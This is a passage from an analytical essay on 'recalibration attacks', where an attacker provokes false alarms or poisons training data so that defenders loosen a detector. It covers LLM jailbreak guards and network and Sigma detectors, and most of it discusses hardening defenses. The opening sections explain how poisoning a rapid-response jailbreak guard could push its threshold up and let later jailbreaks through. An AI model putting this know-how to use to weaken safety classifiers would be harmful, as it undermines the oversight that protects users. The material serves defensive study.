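Huang and colleagues come close to describing a recalibration attack. They argue, but did not test, that false alarms may force the defender to change the threshold and accept a lower detection rate, which would let later jailbreaks through.

In rapid response, the threshold might change without anyone deciding to change it, because the last step resets it automatically. Suppose poisoned training makes 1% of harmless questions score like jailbreaks, and the system holds refusals of harmless questions at 0.1%. The threshold must rise until the guard flags at most a tenth of the questions that score like jailbreaks. If real jailbreaks have the same scores, the guard also catches at most a tenth of them. This follows the earlier rule of budget divided by chaff, with the 0.1% refusal rate as the budget and the 1% of harmless questions as the chaff.

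The effect could be much weaker in practice. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold using the training set, and the guard has already learned to accept the harmless questions in it. Those questions may keep their low scores even if similar new ones score higher, in which case the threshold would hardly move. Poisoning aimed at a rare subject would also affect few of the questions used for the reset. Neither paper reports an experiment that combines poisoning with this step, although it would be easy to run.

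### Would a developer loosen the guard?

The attack is complete only if a developer loosens or withdraws a guard because of false alarms an attacker caused, and a later jailbreak gets through as a result. None of the sources here shows this happening.

A developer whose retrained guard model flags half of all ordinary questions would probably notice before releasing it. The obvious response is to discard the update and keep the old guard. This doesn't make the guard more permissive, but it leaves it untrained on the new jailbreaks, which gives the attacker more time. Perdisci and colleagues' decoys had a similar effect on worm signatures.

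Poisoning aimed at a narrow subject is more likely to remain in place until release. If it made the guard model block legal questions and lawyers complained, the developer might exempt such questions, and an attacker could then try to disguise a harmful request as a legal question. This hypothetical sequence would be a complete recalibration attack, but a developer who traced the problem to the poisoned examples could remove them.

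The Fable 5 launch gives some idea of how a developer responds to ordinary complaints. Anthropic had restricted the model's help with developing advanced language models in a way that users couldn't see. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". It announced a change to the safeguards' visibility but not to their sensitivity.

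In the same statement, Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives while it adapted the classifiers to new threats, and said it was working to reduce them as fast as possible. It had also described the false alarms on biology questions as a short-term drawback, so it presumably meant to block fewer of these questions later. It did not attribute any of the false alarms to an attacker. This fits the second premise only loosely, because the company accepted in advance that many users would complain and did not promise to loosen the classifiers in response.

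The large safety margin is also relevant to the third premise. If a guard blocks many requests that are almost certainly harmless, the developer can stop blocking the safest of them without letting an attack through. The developer can't do this with a guard that has no margin. But a large margin makes false alarms very easy to cause, because an attacker only has to ask an ordinary biology question.

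Anthropic has made each false alarm less disruptive for users. By default, a less capable model answers a blocked request. Users who switch this off can edit the message and try again, according to Anthropic's support page. People who still get an answer have less reason to complain, which should reduce the pressure to loosen the guard.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals that come before the model has written anything, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to refusals by its classifiers for biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It may be aimed mainly at people who probe the guard for gaps, but it would also make it more expensive to trigger false alarms deliberately. Users also pay when the guard wrongly blocks a harmless question, though Anthropic says its false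 positive rates are lowest in these categories, as of September 2026.

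## How to harden a detector

A defender can stop a recalibration attack by making any one of its four premises false. Researchers designed most of the defenses in this section to counter floods or poisoning, and no published test appears to cover a complete recalibration attack.

### Throttling and grouping alerts

Connection tracking, the main remedy for squealing, makes some false alarms harder to cause, but outsiders can still send harmless requests that match a rule. The defender can at least reduce the number of alerts these requests produce.

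A common way to limit the rate of alerts is a token bucket. The detector receives new tokens at a fixed rate and can store a fixed number of them. Each alert uses one token, and the detector drops alerts when it has no tokens left. With *r* new tokens a second and room for *b*, at most *b* + *r*·*T* alerts get through in *T* seconds, however many events the attacker sends.

Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, replayed an 80-second flood of 587,482 packets. They throttled alerts with a token bucket that held up to ten tokens and gained one a second, which cut the number of alerts from 300,299 to 109.

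Throttling can also help the attacker. Once chaff has used up the tokens, the detector will drop the alert for a real attack too. In their 2008 paper, Tedesco and Aickelin therefore gave each step of a possible intrusion its own bucket, so that a flood of alerts about one step can't use up the tokens for the next. They took the steps from an attack graph, a map of the ways an intruder could exploit one vulnerable machine after another. However, they measured only the volume of alerts and the running time, so it's unclear whether alerts about a real intrusion would have got through. Alerts that fit no step in the graph still share one bucket per rule, where chaff can crowd them out.

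Grouping keeps the information that throttling discards. The detector shows the first alert with a count of the repeats, and an analyst can open the group to see the rest. Tedesco and Aickelin calculated that a compressed record of the flood, including the time of every alert, would take 755 kilobytes, compared with 472,192 kilobytes uncompressed. This assumes that the alerts differ only in their times. If an attacker also varies the sender's address or the contents, the defender has to store those differences or lose them.

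An analyst who closes a group shouldn't automatically label everything in it as harmless, since that would speed up an attack through retraining.

Rate limits designed for floods do little against slow chaff. A limiter that adds one token a second allows 86,400 alerts a day, so an attacker can spread 2,000 chaff events over a day and all of them will still raise alerts.

The defender can notice slow chaff by comparing each rule's false alarms with that rule's history. Suppose a detector has 1,600 rules, about as many as in Tedesco and Aickelin's tests, and each raises two false alarms a day on average, at random times. A given rule would raise ten or more on about one day in 21,500. Across all the rules, such a burst would happen by chance about once every two weeks, rare enough to investigate every time. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, since one software update can cause hundreds,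 so the defender would see more bursts than this.

Before anyone edits a detection rule in response to repeated false alarms, an investigation should establish who caused them and whether they were harmless. If ten false alarms a day trigger an investigation, for example, an attacker can stay just under that limit, but eight or nine a day may not be enough to make anyone change the rule.

### Protecting the threshold

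If the defender sets a threshold on trusted data and then freezes it, outsiders can't move it, but false alarms increase as normal behavior changes. Most defenders will therefore need some recent data, and they can limit how much of it comes from any one source.

In the earlier example, 2,000 chaff events a day raised the threshold from 2.33 to 4.0 and reduced the detection rate from 95% to 50%. Suppose the defender counts at most ten events a day from each address when setting the threshold, and that ordinary addresses rarely reach this cap. If all the chaff comes from five addresses, only 50 chaff events count. The table shows the effect of spreading the same 2,000 events over more addresses.

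| Addresses sending chaff | Chaff events that count | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50 | 2.34 | 95% |
| 50 | 500 | 2.55 | 93% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.97 | 85% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 4.0 | 50% |

The cap has no effect on an attacker with 200 addresses. A cap of one event per address would force the attacker to find 2,000. Someone who controls a large botnet may have that many, but an intruder inside a company would need to control 2,000 of its machines. The cap therefore works best where new addresses are hard to obtain, and it works badly where senders can forge them.

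The cap limits how far the attacker can move the threshold, but analysts still get more alerts than they can examine. At a threshold of 2.34, the chaff raises about 1,900 alerts a day on top of roughly 950 ordinary ones, and the defender can examine only 1,000. Grouping alerts by address would help a lot, because the chaff would form only five groups, which fit within the budget alongside the ordinary alerts. The attacker could then hide the real attack in one of the five groups, but would have to launch it from an address the defender already has reason to investigate.

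Legitimate sources can also exceed the cap. Suppose one backup server causes 300 of the 1,000 ordinary alerts. Only ten of those now count under the cap, so the defender sets a lower threshold, and the detector raises at least 1,290 alerts a day. The defender could give that server its own threshold, but would need to do the same for every busy machine.

Reducing a detector's ordinary false alarms may not make it harder to manipulate. *BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) proposes a way to choose which features of network traffic a detector should use. The method ranks each feature by how much its average differs between attacks and benign traffic, and skips features that closely duplicate one already chosen. On a dataset consisting mostly of attacks, detectors using few features raised 21% to 23% fewer false alarms with this method than with the one it builds on, at a similar detection rate.

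However, Ahmad and Ahmed explicitly assume an attacker who uses known kinds of attack, doesn't adapt to the detector, and can't poison its training data. They argue that most malicious traffic fits this description. In the threshold example, their improvement would barely help against chaff, because the maximum detection rate is the alert budget divided by the number of chaff events, regardless of how many ordinary false alarms there are.

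### Replaying known attacks

Before accepting a new threshold, exclusion or model, a defender can test it on recorded attacks and compare the result with the old version's. In the threshold example, the old threshold would catch about 95 of 100 recorded attacks and the new one about 50. The defender might still accept the change, but would at least know how many more of the recorded attacks it misses.

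A replay is less likely to reveal a bad exclusion. If 1% of attacks happen to meet the exclusion's condition, a collection of 100 attacks has only a 63% chance of containing one that does. With 300 attacks, the chance is 95%. Even then, the defender may decide that missing three attacks in 300 is acceptable, although an attacker who knows the condition can meet it every time.

A better test is to alter the recorded attacks so that they meet the new condition. For the Sigma rule that stopped alerting on scheduled task changes made by a machine's own account, the defender could repeat the recorded attack through such an account. If the attack still works and raises no alert, the exclusion has opened a gap, and the defender can judge how hard it would be for an intruder to use that account.

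The defender also has to check that the test is fair. Parikh and colleagues describe a Microsoft model that seemed to catch 92.2% of malware, but some of its features had leaked information about the correct answers. Without the known leaks, the figure dropped to 82.0%. A replay can mislead in the same way if the detector was trained on the recorded attacks, because it may recognize those recordings but miss close variants.

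Replays cover only attacks that the defender knows about or can imagine. Chung and Mok's attacks on worm signatures got past a similar check against recorded traffic, and a recalibration attacker could also plan an attack unlike any in the collection.

### Exclusions that are hard to meet

A defender who has to add an exclusion can choose a condition that is hard for an attacker to meet. Dhananjeyan and U sorted the filenames and folder paths in Sigma's exclusions by whether an ordinary program could match them and by how much they covered.

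| | One specific file | A folder or broad pattern |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any program can match it | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Requires access to a protected folder | 18.4% | 13.3% |

They recommend starting a review with the 12.3% of exclusions (657 of 5,336) that are both broad and open to any program. Reviewers can skip the 18.4% that each cover one file in a place where an intruder needs special permission to write. Software could check a new exclusion before anyone approves it, because the text of the rule shows how broad it is and whether it is open to any program.

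One rule had five exclusions that checked only a program's filename, including those of Chrome and Firefox, so an attacker could have matched one by giving a program the right name. The rule's maintainer replaced the five with three exclusions that check the full path.

If an exclusion uses a full path, the false alarms return whenever somebody installs the software in a different folder. If the rule checks only the end of the path, an attacker can match it by creating a folder with the same name as a protected one in a place where anyone can write. An intruder who already has administrator rights can write to the real folder. If the exclusion covers that entire folder, as 40.3% of exclusions on protected paths do, the intruder can use any filename in it.

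Sorting exclusions this way shows which are easy to exploit, but those aren't necessarily mistakes. Dhananjeyan and U point out that a broad exclusion may be correct for a company that runs the excluded software everywhere.

### Expiry dates

Dhananjeyan and U suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that somebody has to decide to keep it. If the harmless activity is still going on when the exclusion lapses, the alerts come back and the defender can renew the exclusion. If they don't come back, the rule is stricter again without adding false alarms.

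The recorded removals support the idea that routine maintenance isn't enough. Of the exclusions that maintainers removed, 52% were removed within six months and 76% within a year. After about two years, removals almost stopped. Maintainers also keep adding exclusions to old rules. The median age of a rule when an exclusion was added was 492 days, so a review soon after a rule's release would miss most of them.

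But expiry dates create work. The record ended with 1,381 tracked exclusions still in force. If each needed renewal once a year, Sigma's maintainers would have to review more than five every working day, and they might start renewing them without checking them. Reviewing the riskiest first would make the work more manageable. Nobody seems to have measured whether expiry dates improve detection in practice.

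An attacker can also adapt to an expiry date by striking before it, or by resuming the chaff when the exclusion lapses, so that renewal looks justified. If the false alarms return, the defender should therefore look for their source again, especially if they stopped for months and resumed on the day the exclusion expired.

Some systems already make temporary changes automatically. When the home gateway detector that Bilal and colleagues designed finds repeated signs of trouble in a connection, it reduces that connection's share of the network for a fixed time, then restores the full share if no further signs appear. This change restricts traffic rather than loosening the detector, but a defender could put the same kind of timer on a raised threshold.

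Since August 2024, Sigma's format has also allowed central filters, which apply one exclusion to many rules. Keeping the exclusion in one place makes it easier to review and expire, but a bad exclusion then opens a gap in all of those rules.

### Rollback

A defender who discovers a recalibration attack needs a clean version of the detector to restore. This requires storing every version of the model or rule, along with its threshold and a record of the data used to produce it.

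Sigma maintainers tend to roll back a rule change quickly or not at all. Long and Evans found 383 cases in which maintainers changed a rule and later restored the earlier version, and Dhananjeyan and U reproduced that count. The median time to restoration was 114.5 hours, just under five days. An attacker who waits a month after a change would avoid most of these reversals.

Rolling back a model also discards everything useful it has learned since. If the poisoning was gradual, the defender may not know which version is clean, or may have deleted the last clean one. A defender who has recorded where each training example came from can make a more precise repair by removing one source's examples and retraining on the rest. Microsoft did something similar in the Defender case when it filtered the fake traffic out of its training data.

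The defender can also keep the old version of the detector running in the background and store the alerts that only it would have raised. Nobody has to read these alerts every day, but an investigator can search them if an intrusion is discovered later, which removes one of the attacker's main advantages over plain flooding. The defender can do the same with exclusions by recording each match without raising an alert. This takes extra storage and computing, and the record only helps once someone has a reason to search it.

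### Robust statistics

A defender who retrains may want a learning method that a small share of planted data can't move far. The best-known attempt for network traffic is *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

Researchers studied a detector that looks for unusual surges in traffic on a large network, such as a flood meant to knock a website offline. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic on the network's links rises and falls together. The detector treats these patterns as normal and raises an alert when too much traffic doesn't fit them.

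An attacker can poison a PCA-based detector by adding irregular amounts of extra traffic along one route. This increases the variance of traffic on that route, so PCA includes large swings there in its model of normal traffic, and a later flood along the same route looks normal. In early tests on a research network, the detector missed 4% of attacks without poisoning and 24% when the attacker had increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% during training.

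The attacker can also start small and increase the extra traffic every week. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports that weekly growth of 5% or 15% made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect, but was harder to notice.

Variance is easy to manipulate because it depends on squared distances, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE replaces it with a measure based on medians. A similar change helps a simpler detector with a single measurement. In the earlier example, the threshold was three standard deviations above the mean, and an attacker raised it by repeatedly planting values just below it. The defender can make this harder by replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, scaled to match the standard deviation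 on clean data.

| Share of values the attacker supplies | Highest threshold with mean and standard deviation | Highest threshold with medians |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| 5% | 4.24 | 3.26 |
| 10% | No limit | 3.57 |
| 20% | No limit | 4.47 |

The medians depend on how many values the attacker plants above the normal range, but not on how far above it those values are. The attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating the process or by sending far more extreme chaff that analysts confirm as harmless. The protection ends when the attacker supplies half of the data and controls the median.

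In tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, poisoning brought the original detector close to random guessing, while the robust version remained much harder to evade. This is strong evidence that robust statistics help against silent poisoning. The attacker didn't rely on analysts to confirm false alarms, so the tests cover only part of a recalibration attack. Balachandran later proved a limit on what any method of this kind can achieve without labels.

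### Rejecting harmful training examples

A defender can also test each new example before training on it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues call this Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They trained a spam filter on a small set of emails with and without the new one, then compared how well the two versions classified other emails. If adding the new email caused too many errors, they rejected it.

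Each test used only 20 training emails and 50 test emails, and was repeated five times with different emails. Adding one email to such a small training set has a visible effect, whereas in a set of 10,000 the effect would usually be too small to measure.

The Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defense identified every email from the dictionary attack in tests without rejecting ordinary spam. It couldn't reliably identify emails from the focused attack, because training on them may not make the filter misclassify messages in the test set.

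A recalibration attacker has the same advantage. Suppose the chaff resembles a planned attack, and analysts have correctly labeled it harmless. If the test set contains similar attacks, training on the chaff makes the detector miss some of them, so RONI rejects the chaff. But if the planned attack is new, the test set has nothing like it, and RONI detects no harm. RONI also judges each example separately, so it may accept a thousand chaff events that each move the model a little.

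Rejecting training examples that lower the detection rate can also exclude useful ones. If the model learns to accept a legitimate new program that behaves somewhat like malware, its detection rate may fall slightly. But if the defender rejects that example every time, the false alarms about the program will continue. The method is also slow because the defender has to train several small models for each new example.

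The second defense in the paper deserves some suspicion because it raises the threshold in response to false alarms that an attacker caused, which is the second premise of a recalibration attack. SpamBayes normally uses fixed thresholds, and Nelson and colleagues tried setting them from the data instead. After a dictionary attack, the higher thresholds keep more legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but spam also needs a higher score before the filter blocks it.

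### Limiting each source's share of the training data

The cap on calibration data also works for training data. To choose a cap, the defender needs to know how many planted examples an attack would take. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates this number for three common anomaly detection methods, assuming an attacker who adds carefully chosen benign examples until the detector accepts a real attack. It checks the estimates against standard test data. If an attack needs at least 300 examples and each source can add up to ten, the attacker needs at least 30 sources.

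To limit attackers' influence in other ways, Parikh and colleagues at Microsoft recommend keeping the proportions of malicious and harmless examples fixed during training, and checking incoming data for anomalies before the models learn from it. Fixed proportions prevent a wave of chaff from increasing the harmless share of the training data, but the chaff can still displace ordinary harmless examples.

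They also combine many models that differ in their features, training data and learning methods. An attacker who has shifted one model may still have to get past the others. In one test, they added up to ten classifiers with random outputs. The combined detection rate fell from 96.2% to 95.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. This shows that the combination can work well despite useless models, which is easier than resisting an attacker who makes several models wrong in the same way. If all the models retrain on the same analysts' labels, one batch of chaff could shift them together.

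### The cost of adapting slowly

Most of these defenses make the detector slower to accept new behavior, whether it comes from an attacker or from ordinary users. In the threshold example, suppose the defender lets the threshold rise by at most 0.05 a week. An attacker who wants to raise it from 2.33 to 4.0 must now send chaff for about 34 weeks, nearly half a million events in total. That gives the defender far more time to find the source.

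Suppose instead that benign scores spread out by 13% because employees have started using new software. The threshold should rise to 2.63, which takes six weeks under the same limit. Over those six weeks, the defender gets about 22,000 extra false alarms, and the analysts may start adding exclusions to cope with them.

Robust statistics have a similar drawback. Suppose a software update moves 20% of legitimate values from around 0 to 6. A threshold based on the mean and standard deviation rises to 8.9, so the detector accepts the new values at once. A threshold based on medians rises only to about 4.5, so every value from the updated software raises an alert. The values alone don't show that the software is legitimate.

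*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a conflict between adapting to new threats and resisting deception. One example is a malware classifier that learns only from signs of malice and ignores signs of harmlessness. An attacker can't fool this classifier by adding harmless material to a malicious file, but it is less accurate overall. Microsoft's antivirus service uses three such models alongside other defenses, so the models' weaknesses matter less.

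A defender could run one detector that adapts quickly and another that changes only after a careful review. An attacker who had trained the fast detector to ignore something would still have to get past the slow one. The slow detector would raise more false alarms as it aged, so the defender would need to reserve part of the alert budget for it and avoid loosening it when those alarms became annoying.

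How slowly a detector should adapt depends on how quickly legitimate behavior changes. A limit of 0.05 a week would do little harm on a factory network that runs the same few programs for years. At a software company whose developers install new tools every day, the threshold would constantly lag behind legitimate behavior, and a cap on each source or a replay test would probably work better.
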